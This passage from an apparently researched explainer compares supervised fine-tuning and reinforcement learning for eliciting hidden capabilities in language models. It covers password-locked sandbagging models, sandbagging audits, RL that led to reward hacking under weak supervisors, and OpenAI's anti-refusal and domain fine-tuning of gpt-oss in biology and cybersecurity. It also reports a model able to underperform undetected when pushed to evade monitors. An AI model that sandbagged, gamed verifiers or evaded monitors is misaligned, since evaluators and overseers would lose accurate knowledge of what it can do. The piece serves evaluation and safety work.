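bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. This comes to 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.08 bits at 1% and 0.01 bits at 0.1%. At 1%, a full round of 640 attempts yields about 52 bits. A failure is what everyone expected, so it carries almost nothing. A success carries 6.6 bits, but only one attempt in 100 succeeds.

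Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a guide to a popular training library, repeats a rule of thumb that policy-gradient methods such as GRPO extract about one bit of information per episode, which is the maximum for a pass-or-fail reward. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) adds that a single rollout can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the information per token is tiny.

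A demonstration carries −log₂ p(y) bits of information, where p(y) is the model's probability of writing exactly that text. If the model gives each of 300 tokens a probability of 0.8, the demonstration carries about 97 bits. At a 1% success rate, an evaluator would need about 1,200 attempts to get as much information from rewards. This is why SFT can take far less compute than RL when the model rarely shows the ability.

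Comparing the two by bits overstates how useful a demonstration is, because most of its bits describe wording and layout. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, argue that SFT cannot separate the useful part from the rest, so the model has to absorb both. In RL, the features that lead to success correlate with the reward, while irrelevant variation cancels out over many samples.

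One paper compared reinforcement learning (RL) with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) while limiting how many parameters training could adjust. With 13 trainable parameters, RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while SFT reached 83%. With 120 parameters, RL reached 95% and SFT 84%. The 13 parameters take up only 26 bytes, which can hold little new mathematics, so the RL gain looks like elicitation of existing ability. Some of the gain may only reflect a change in output format. In the same paper's results for a different training and evaluation set-up, the untrained model already scores 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 parameters raises that to 91.8%.

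SFT can teach a model new abilities as well as elicit hidden ones, because a demonstration may contain a fact or a method that the model would never have produced. RL only reinforces what the model writes itself. A gain after SFT on thousands of demonstrations is therefore weaker evidence of a hidden ability than the same gain after SFT on one.

The demonstrator can also hold the model back, because the model learns to copy the demonstrator's mistakes. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses a simplified model of training in which RL amplifies every strategy that works on the training tasks, while SFT reinforces only the strategies in the demonstrations. If a model has a better method than its demonstrator, SFT may push it towards the demonstrator's worse method.

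### How many demonstrations unlock a hidden ability

Greenblatt and colleagues ran both SFT and RL on password-locked models. They added a fourth task, MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers subjects from anatomy to law. The locked model, a version of Mistral-7B, had to choose an answer without writing any reasoning.

| Task | Source of the demonstrations | Number usually needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
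| Writing programs | GPT-4 | Often one | Close to the score with the password |
| Mathematics | GPT-4 | Often one | Close to the score with the password |
| Explaining faults in programs | Reference explanations | A few | Well below the score with the password |
| MMLU | Correct choices | A few hundred | Close to the score with the password |

The researchers suggest that MMLU needed more examples because a choice among options is less informative than a full written answer, and easier to memorise. A choice among four options carries at most 2 bits, so 300 choices carry at most 600 bits.

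One worked program can't teach a model to solve hundreds of different programming problems, so it must mostly make the model use abilities it already has. The experimenters knew this was the case here, but an evaluator can apply the same reasoning to an ordinary model. The fewer demonstrations it takes to raise the score across a varied set of problems, the harder it is to argue that the model learned the ability from them.

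The shortfall on explaining faults came from the demonstrations. The researchers had used RL to train the strong behaviour for this task, which made it better than the reference explanations. When they used the strong model's own answers as demonstrations instead, the locked model came very close to its score with the password.

After fine-tuning on answers from a weaker model, Llama-7B, the locked models scored higher than Llama-7B but often far below their scores with the password, and more data did not close this gap. They probably beat Llama-7B because its errors were too hard to imitate in full. The researchers checked whether performance peaked partway through training, before the models had learned to copy those errors, and found only a small peak, on mathematics. They point out that Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3 for biological, chemical and cyber risks used demonstrations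 from an earlier Claude, which weakens the conclusions one can draw from it.

Demonstrations from one kind of problem usually unlocked others. This held across mathematical topics, and between mathematics and programming when the researchers had locked both in one model. It often held even when each subject had its own password, although results on MMLU varied by subject. The researchers interpret this to mean that correctness in general is more prominent to the model than correctness in a particular subject, such as biology.

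Training on the weak behaviour itself produced a gain on two of the four tasks, but it was small compared with the effect of good demonstrations. The gain was strongest when the researchers made four times as many passes through the data as they used for good demonstrations. For MMLU, they removed this gain by changing the answers they used to create the strong behaviour. Still, some of any SFT gain could come from disturbing the weights rather than from the content of the demonstrations.

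The researchers tried three training lengths for each number of demonstrations (256, 512 or 1,024 passes for a single demonstration) and kept the one with the best test score. This makes the SFT results slightly too favourable, though picking the best of three averages is unlikely to explain gains this large.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting and activation steering, neither of which changes the weights. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it runs. They tested ordinary password-locked models and a type built to be more resistant. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability of both types, but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the more resistant type. Combining techniques also helped, and they recommend fine-tuning wherever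 the evaluator has the access to do it.

### When training raises the score by more than the password

The UK AI Security Institute's results in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* confirm that SFT may need very little data, even with a 70-billion-parameter model. For each evaluation, the testers chose one transcript in which a Claude Opus model solved a task that was difficult for the model under test. They fine-tuned the model on that transcript for many passes and kept the highest-scoring version. This fully elicited the capabilities of both underperforming models on the affected tasks.

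SFT also raised the scores of some honest models. One gained 10 percentage points on a set of graduate-level science questions, and the testers continued to suspect it of sandbagging. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which the testers knew to be an ordinary model, gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks, and it gained the same amount after training on a programming transcript. A rise after SFT therefore shows that the earlier score was too low, but not that the model was sandbagging.

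Training raised one underperforming model's score on hacking exercises by about 36 points, while its password raised it by only 13. The model may have been under-elicited in the ordinary way even with its password, it may have learned how to use the tools from the transcript, and luck may have inflated the score because the testers chose the best version. Evaluators who use a password-locked model to calibrate a method should expect that training will sometimes raise the score more than the password does, and shouldn't treat the whole rise as recovered ability.

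Tic-tac-toe gave the largest and least meaningful gains. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by replaying the moves in the demonstration, and most models reached nearly 100%. A verifier that checks who won is entirely accurate here, and a second verifier would give the same result. The evaluator has to vary the opponent or the opening position to find out whether the model can play.

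The study lists two situations in which SFT may not be practical. Demonstrations from another model can disrupt a reasoning model's distinctive way of working through problems. On open-ended tasks such as research, people may be unable to write good enough demonstrations. RL is an alternative in both cases if someone can judge the results.

### Weak demonstrations followed by RL

Sometimes the supervisors are less capable than the model, so neither their demonstrations nor their judgements are reliable. Ryd and colleagues studied this case in April 2026, using sandbagging models and weaker supervisors on problems in mathematics, science and programming. Neither SFT on the supervisors' demonstrations nor RL on their judgements was reliable alone, and RL without SFT nearly always led to reward hacking. SFT followed by RL worked much better, apparently because even poor demonstrations stopped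 the models from sandbagging, so RL had genuine attempts to reinforce.

This fits the information argument above. A model that consistently sandbags rarely produces a good answer, but it may easily produce one that fools a weak judge, so early rewards mostly go to exploits. Supervised fine-tuning uses demonstrations, which don't depend on what the model happens to try.

The result depended on the model being unable to tell training from deployment. If it could, it might perform well in training and go back to underperforming afterwards. The evaluator should therefore give the training tasks the same format, tools and instructions as real use, and test the trained model in conditions as close to real use as possible.

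SFT before RL doesn't always help. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites studies in which SFT made later RL less effective, and others in which RL alone beat several combinations of the two. In other work it cites, researchers found that some apparent improvements over plain SFT-then-RL came from bugs in the training software. After they fixed the bugs, plain SFT-then-RL gave the best results. Another study in the survey recommends starting RL from an early stage of SFT, as do Greenblatt and colleagues.

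### Does RL generalise better than SFT?

A 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues popularised the claim that SFT memorises while RL generalises. According to *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026), Chu and colleagues found that SFT lowered scores on unfamiliar variants of the training tasks by 8–80%, while RL raised them by 3–61%. If this were always true, an evaluator testing on new tasks would see a hidden ability after RL but miss it after SFT.

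Later work suggests that many comparisons gave SFT too little data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other reasoning benchmarks. RL raised its average score on those benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8. The usual comparison gives SFT one correct answer per question, but RL used eight attempts at each, so the researchers matched the two methods in four ways.

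| What SFT received | Examples | Result on the other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer to every question with a known solution | About 15,000 | Worse than RL |
| One right answer to each question that RL had solved | About 10,000 | Better than with 15,000 |
| As many right answers as RL had produced | About 39,000 | Slightly worse than RL |
| As many answers as RL had produced, right and wrong | About 138,000 | As good as RL or better |

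With the full 138,000 examples, of which 90% came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger model, SFT did better than RL. But this method still depends on optimising against a verifier, because it needed RL to produce the RL-trained model's answers and a verifier to separate the right answers from the wrong ones. The experiment shows that SFT can pass on what RL has found, but not whether SFT could have found it without RL.

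Some of the measured differences probably come from answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the original model scored 9.2%, the RL-trained model 45.7%, and a model fine-tuned on the larger model's answers 1.1%. Guessing would give about 10%, so the scoring program probably failed to find most of the fine-tuned model's answers. An evaluator could easily mistake that low score for a failure to generalise.

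SFT also needs enough training time. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned several models on about 20,000 long mathematical solutions and tracked their scores in other subjects. These scores often fell at first, then recovered and rose above the starting point. The low point tended to coincide with the longest responses, in which the models tried one unproductive approach after another. An evaluator who tested only an early checkpoint would conclude that SFT had done harm.

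Repeating a small set of examples helped more than training once on a larger set. Qwen3-14B scored 44.1% on graduate-level science questions before training. With the number of updates fixed at 640, it scored 46.8% after one pass through 20,000 examples and 59.9% after eight passes through 2,500. Overfitting became obvious only when the researchers combined long training with a high, constant learning rate.

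The quality of the demonstrations mattered too. Training on a set of poorer mathematical solutions cut Qwen3-14B's programming score from 37.5% to 20.4%. But worked solutions to a toy game, in which the player combines numbers to reach a target, raised its score on the AIME 2024 contest from 14.7% to 41.7%, even though they contained no contest mathematics. Ren and colleagues think the model picked up habits such as checking its work and backtracking. The same data raised the AIME score of a weaker model, InternLM2.5-20B, only from 1.7% to 2.3%. Qwen3-14B's large gain suggests that it already knew much of the mathematics but wasn't using it well.

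### What training makes a model forget

Forgetting matters in an elicitation test because a difficult task may require several abilities. If SFT improves a model's choice of exploits in a hacking exercise but makes it worse at following the tool's format, the final score will understate what the model could do.

RL usually does less damage than SFT to a model's existing abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using different settings. They then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between new and old tasks. Both methods improved performance on the new task to similar levels, but SFT caused much larger losses on the old ones, where RL caused almost none.

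Models forgot more when the KL divergence between the trained and original models, measured on the new task, was larger. A curve based on this one number explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. The training method mattered mainly because it affected how far the model moved from the original. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT to train a model on answers from an RL-trained one, it forgot no more than the RL-trained model had.

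In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They also tested SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training. This still caused more forgetting than RL for a similar gain. Generating fresh answers from the current model at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially. Removing the KL penalty from RL made little difference in most cases. Expert iteration also trains on fresh answers, so it may have the same advantage even though it uses the SFT loss.

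*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that SFT learned a set of science questions faster than RL but disrupted more of the model's existing circuits, and it suggests that KL divergence alone does not fully predict forgetting. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found negligible loss of instruction-following after RL in one family of models. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, though, a Qwen model trained with SFT on demonstrations from a larger Qwen model beat the RL-trained models on graduate-level science questions outside its training subject. A Gemma model forgot far more after learning from the same teacher, so an evaluator should prefer demonstrations that resemble the model's own style.

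### A fair comparison

Every arm of the comparison should start from the same copy of the model, with the same training tasks, tools and limits on the length of answers. Five arms separate the main explanations:

- the best prompt from an automatic search, with the weights frozen
- SFT on demonstrations
- RL against the training verifier
- SFT on the same demonstrations, followed by RL
- SFT on uninformative answers, with the same number of examples and passes as the real demonstrations

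The uninformative answers should come from a weak model, or from the original model with no selection for correctness. Wrong answers from a capable model won't do, because they may contain useful steps. Hou and colleagues found that adding 98,000 of them improved their SFT results. With the original model's own answers, the first update does nothing on average, since

Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

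where the sums run over all answers and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Any gain must then come from chance, from repeated passes over a limited sample, or from general disturbance of the weights.

The evaluator should tune each arm with equal effort, trying the same number of settings and choosing among them on the selection tasks. Using identical settings for every arm is unfair, because a learning rate that suits RL may be useless for SFT. The evaluator should also try several training lengths for the SFT arm, because of the temporary fall that Ren and colleagues observed.

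Greenblatt and colleagues used about one GPU-hour for each SFT run and three for each RL run, but those figures leave out the cost of obtaining demonstrations and building verifiers. If a demonstration costs d, SFT on N of them costs Nd plus training. RL costs V + T(r + v) plus training, where V is the cost of building and auditing the verifier, T the number of rollouts, r the cost of generating one, and v the cost of checking it. When people have to check the answers, checking can be the largest cost. If a verifier selects the demonstrations, the cost of SFT should include the verifier too.

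The reserved verifier should score every arm on the final tasks, with the same number of attempts and at several values of k. It should score the demonstrator in the same way, since improvement from SFT may stop near the demonstrator's level.

The numbers in the next table are invented. There are 200 final tasks with 100 attempts at each, and the demonstrator scores 26% with a single attempt. The evaluator pays $100 for each of 50 demonstrations, $100 for an SFT run and $4,000 for the training verifier. Generating, checking and training on each of 30,000 RL rollouts costs $0.05. The prompt search uses 10,000 rollouts, also at $0.05 each.

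| Arm | Cost | Training verifier, pass@1 | Reserved verifier, pass@1 | Reserved, pass@10 | Reserved, pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompt | $4,500 | 5% | 4% | 15% | 38% |
| SFT on uninformative answers | $100 | 8% | 7% | 18% | 39% |
| SFT on demonstrations | $5,100 | 24% | 22% | 36% | 45% |
| RL | $5,500 | 38% | 14% | 24% | 33% |
| SFT, then RL | $10,600 | 45% | 41% | 50% | 55% |

RL scores much higher than SFT on the training verifier but lower on the reserved verifier. Most of RL's apparent gain came from wrong answers that the training verifier accepted, although its rise from 4% to 14% is probably real (the 95% interval for the difference is about 4 to 16 points, treating the two tests as independent). RL also solved fewer problems than the best prompt at k = 100. This could reflect a loss of variety in its answers, but a 5-point difference on 200 tasks could also be chance.

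SFT on demonstrations made the model much more reliable, with a gain of 18 points. Training on uninformative answers gained 3 points, so at most a small part of the improvement came from disturbing the weights. At k = 100, SFT is ahead of prompting by 7 points, with an uncertainty of nearly 10 either way, so the demonstrations may have taught the model nothing new and only made it use existing abilities more often. The model's 22% is close to the demonstrator's 26%, so the demonstrator's ability may have limited how much the model improved.

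The combined arm scored well above the demonstrator. It beat SFT alone by 19 points, with an interval of about 10 to 28 points, so optimising against the verifier achieved something that these demonstrations had not. At k = 100 it beat the best prompt by 17 points, and the interval excludes zero. The original model could not solve some of the problems it solved within 100 attempts, and the tests for newly learned ability apply to those problems.

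The combined arm cost about twice as much as either method alone. For the same $10,600, the evaluator could have bought 105 demonstrations for SFT or run 132,000 rollouts of RL. If the demonstrator's skill was the limit, more demonstrations from the same source would probably not have helped much, and it would be better to pay for a few from someone more skilled. More RL against a verifier that the model had already learned to exploit would mostly have produced more false successes. The evaluator should repair the verifier and repeat the RL arm before concluding that the demonstrations were necessary.

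## How developers have used the method before release

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a language model whose weights anyone can download. Before the release, an OpenAI team tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, mainly with RL. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test in enough detail to follow the team's main decisions.

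Developers of earlier open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. This is weak evidence about what a determined user could do, because someone with the weights can train the refusals away. OpenAI also could not withdraw its model after release if a later test revealed a problem.

### The question and the assumed attacker

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss to the High level in biology or cybersecurity, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. It left out the framework's third category, AI self-improvement, because the model was far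 from High there and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

The imagined attacker knows machine learning, has good RL infrastructure, can collect specialised data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. To play this role, the team used OpenAI's own RL software and ran the model at its highest reasoning setting. Few real attackers have training software that good, but a worst-case test should assume a skilled attacker. The test did not cover better-funded efforts. METR (2025), which reviewed the method, gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes the new weights.

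Training had two parts. The first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The second trained it on tasks from the relevant domain. The team also tested a version with only the anti-refusal training, which helps to distinguish capabilities that refusals had hidden from those that the domain training added.

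### The cybersecurity run

| Tasks | Use |
|---|---|
| 264 capture-the-flag challenges (high school, collegiate and uncategorised) | Training |
| Cybench, a public benchmark, without the challenges that overlapped with the other sets | Deciding when to stop |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Final score |
| Five simulated networks, called cyber ranges | Final score |

The team split the challenges three ways, as an evaluator needs to, and held back the hardest for the end. The main danger was that the model would find the flags online. The team had o3, another OpenAI model, search several times for sites with solutions or source code for the challenges, and blocked every site it found. They also blocked any page containing a challenge's flag or name, except for a few names that were ordinary security terms. They saw no cheating through the browser.

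OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12. A challenge that the model solves once in 16 attempts counts as 75% solved under the standard estimator, so these scores measure how often a user would succeed at least once in 12 attempts rather than how reliably the model succeeds on a single attempt.

Training raised the score on the professional challenges slightly, to 3 percentage points below o3's, but the gain was within the confidence intervals. Wallace and colleagues call these 95% intervals, but they run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the resampled scores, which would normally make them 90% intervals. They also resampled only the attempts at each challenge, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty from the choice of challenges. Correcting both problems would widen the intervals, so the gain would still be within them.

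No model completed any of the cyber ranges unaided. The paper implies that some models succeeded with hints, but the model card states that none did.

The team found several reasons for the small gain. The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing hardly helped. After training with a browser, the model made no attempt to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses in long tasks, such as running slow commands until time ran out, mishandling tools, or abandoning a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on tasks that exercise these skills.

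Wallace and colleagues then tried three other methods and report that none added more than four points:

- **SFT:** They fine-tuned the model on successful attempts by a precursor to o3. In a second version, gpt-oss first reworded those attempts in its own style, so that they would differ less from what it would normally write.
- **Internal selection:** At each step the model proposed several next actions and chose one.
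- **Best-of-k:** They gave the model more attempts at each challenge and counted any success.

The four-point limit for best-of-k presumably applies to the numbers of attempts they actually ran, because the curve they fitted keeps rising. They used

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the success rate of one attempt and α allows for attempts that tend to fail together. If α is 1, this is the ordinary formula for independent attempts. If it were 0.5, 367 attempts would be worth only about 19 independent ones. From the fitted curve, they estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set.

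The paper gives no error range for this number. If the curve was fitted to the usual 16 attempts per challenge, it has been extended to about 23 times that many attempts. The fitted failure rate also eventually falls faster than the power law that Schaeffer and colleagues found for mixtures of easy and very hard problems, so the true number could be higher. Wallace and colleagues think hundreds of attempts might be practical for a well-funded group searching open-source code for weaknesses, but would deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

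### The biology run

For biology, the team trained the model to use a web browser while it reasoned. The training data combined public and internal question sets, browsing tasks and anti-refusal data. It also included a synthetic set for teaching the model to find errors in laboratory protocols, the skill on which it had trailed human experts most in early experiments. METR had recommended data of this kind.

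The main results come from four benchmarks. An answer key is enough to grade the multiple-choice questions in Tacit Knowledge. GPT-4o graded the short answers in ProtocolQA, and another OpenAI model used a rubric to grade the long answers in Gryphon Free Response. OpenAI checked the rubric grader against a biosecurity expert but did not publish the grader's error rates.

| Benchmark | Expert baseline | Trained gpt-oss against experts | Trained gpt-oss against o3 |
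|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Tacit Knowledge | 80% | Below | One point above |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | Below | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | Below | Below |

The comparisons with o3 come from the paper, which tested a near-final version of gpt-oss. In the model card, too, o3 scores highest on Tacit Knowledge. The trained model matched o3 on average across four further benchmarks from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. Asking several copies of the model and taking the most common answer did not help.

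Wallace and colleagues do not describe a separate task set for deciding when to stop the biology run, and they plot benchmark scores over the course of training. If they used these scores to choose which version to report, the reported results would be slightly too high, which is a safer error in a worst-case test than results that are too low.

The team attributes most of the improvement to anti-refusal training and browsing. The clearest case is Gryphon Free Response, where the released gpt-oss model scored zero because it always refused, but passed the expert baseline after training. The model must already have had much of the knowledge, which its refusals hid. When other models refused the same questions, the team used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get answers without training. Prompting might have revealed the knowledge in gpt-oss too, in which case that knowledge would be a hidden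 capability.

The browsing gain is different because some of the information comes from web pages rather than the model's weights. The higher score measures the model and browser together. A user could still get the same gain, so it counts towards the risk, but it isn't evidence that the model had hidden knowledge.

ProtocolQA is the better test of whether the model had a hidden skill, because the model refused few of the questions, had a browser, and was trained partly on data aimed at the same skill. It still scored below the experts, so RL may have improved it somewhat but did not uncover expert-level ability.

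The most useful parts of the training were therefore also the easiest to copy. People had already published "uncensored" versions of other open models, and gpt-oss could use a browser before this run. An attacker with far less than a seven-figure budget could probably get much of the same gain in biology.

The team also looked at whether an attacker could benefit from restoring data that OpenAI had removed. Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several sets of biology-related text. The team gave the same anti-refusal training to o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not halved, and the two models scored about the same on biology. They take this as a sign that extra biology text may not bring quick gains. The evidence is indirect because the two models differ in other ways. The paper still lists further pre-training (the initial training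 on large amounts of text) among the methods that might raise the scores.

### What the test supports

The test makes it unlikely that gpt-oss had a large cybersecurity ability that a modest training run would have brought out, since RL, SFT and internal selection all gave small gains or none. In biology, the test shows that refusals hid a good deal of knowledge, but that removing them did not lift the model clearly above o3.

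It is harder to say how much a better search would have found. The 264 training challenges covered cryptography well but included no unknown flaws in real software. The agent worked alone with basic tools, although other researchers have improved results with systems that track progress and delegate subtasks to other agents. OpenAI describes the cybersecurity scores as probable lower bounds for these reasons. The team reports no positive control, such as a run on a model whose known cybersecurity ability had been deliberately suppressed. The biology run shows that the RL software could remove refusals, but not that it could recover a suppressed hacking skill from 264 challenges.

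The team did not further train the other open models in its comparison, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, so it compared the best version it could make of gpt-oss with weaker versions of its rivals. This makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it probably was, which strengthens the claim that the release added little. The comparison does not show whether gpt-oss is dangerous in itself. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could together reach the High level.

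The claim about High capability depends heavily on o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and the trained gpt-oss mostly scored lower than o3. But METR points out that o3 had at the time beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology evaluations except ProtocolQA. Much therefore depended on this one benchmark, which has 108 questions. For a score near 50%, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 9 percentage points either way.

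METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them. Readers can check that the trained model scored below o3 on most benchmarks, but not how far either model was from those thresholds.

The outside review improved the test. METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent. It considers five of those six implemented and the other, which concerned the criteria, partly addressed. One recommendation led the team to rerun every model on a corrected version of ProtocolQA, because the earlier version had overestimated performance. But OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, so reviewers could not ask for a much larger data collection. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval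 to publish. It removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request and says this did not change its conclusions.

### What developers disclose about other models

Redwood Research describes two common ways to elicit dangerous capabilities. Developers can prompt a "helpful-only" model, which has little or no tendency to refuse, or fine-tune a model on the dangerous task itself. The gpt-oss team did both. A helpful-only model is more convenient because, as Redwood Research notes, developers can use the same one to test many capabilities.

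In 2026, Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 from different points in training. Some had broad safety training, while the "helpful-only" snapshots had no safeguards or harmlessness training. These correspond to the anti-refusal version of gpt-oss. They remove refusal as a reason for a low score, but they weren't trained on the dangerous task.

In its earlier policy, Anthropic recognised that better elicitation can make an existing model more capable. Its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1 explains that six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation methods was enough to require a new full assessment. The rule did not require that assessment to include RL or fine-tuning.

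A helpful-only model may also be hard to make. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) points out that developers may train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, so there may be no earlier version without refusals and they have to build one for the test. According to *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, existing helpful-only models fail to comply fully with some harmful requests, and simple anti-refusal training generalises poorly. A low score from one of these models could therefore be partly due to refusals.

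A year after the gpt-oss test, OpenAI described less intensive elicitation for a much more capable model. The introduction to the capability tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names scaffolding and prompting as elicitation methods. It mentions fine-tuning only as one of the things that could elicit more capability than the tests did, and it discloses no RL or fine-tuning on the dangerous tasks.

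For some of the biology tests, OpenAI used a helpful-only version of Astra, which did not always score higher than the standard model. On a test of predicting protein function, it scored 0.35, against 0.40 for the standard model. For other tests, OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. This raised Astra's score on the Tacit Knowledge questions from 63.3% to 90%, a gain of 16 questions out of 60, and took it past the 80% threshold. The adjusted score is a safe upper limit on what Astra would have scored on that test if it had answered the questions it refused, but it doesn't allow for wrong answers that training might have corrected.

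Astra scored 41.4% on ProtocolQA, or 45.4% with refusals counted as correct, both below the expert baseline of 54%. OpenAI still treats Astra as High in biology, as a precaution, because it passed the thresholds on the other three tests. The set of tests had changed since the o3 decision, and Astra passed the threshold on TroubleshootingBench, whereas o3 had not. Even so, a model can now be rated High while failing the benchmark that had seemed decisive for gpt-oss, so METR's request for published criteria seems well founded.

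Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes multiple-choice and open-ended questions, expert red-teaming and outside testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Its section on these risks mentions neither fine-tuning to raise the scores nor a version of the model without refusals. Experts could still try to get round refusals by hand, but readers can't tell how much the refusals affected the results.

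These developers have one good reason to do less than the gpt-oss team. They keep the weights of these models private, so testing with prompts and tools matches what customers could do, unless the developer offers fine-tuning as a service.

Keeping a model's weights private doesn't make training unnecessary if the concern is sandbagging, because the model itself would be holding back. OpenAI reports that when it pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. Because OpenAI set up that situation, the result doesn't show that Astra sandbagged in the real tests, but it is still a reason to train on the tested task instead of only prompting a helpful-only model.

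Outside evaluators can review a developer's training or do their own. For gpt-oss, METR reviewed OpenAI's data, method and transcripts while OpenAI did the training, so the weights did not have to leave the company. The UK AI Security Institute did its own fine-tuning in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, but on open-weight models that researchers had prepared for the exercise. To do the same with an unreleased model, it would need fine-tuning access from the developer and enough time to use it.
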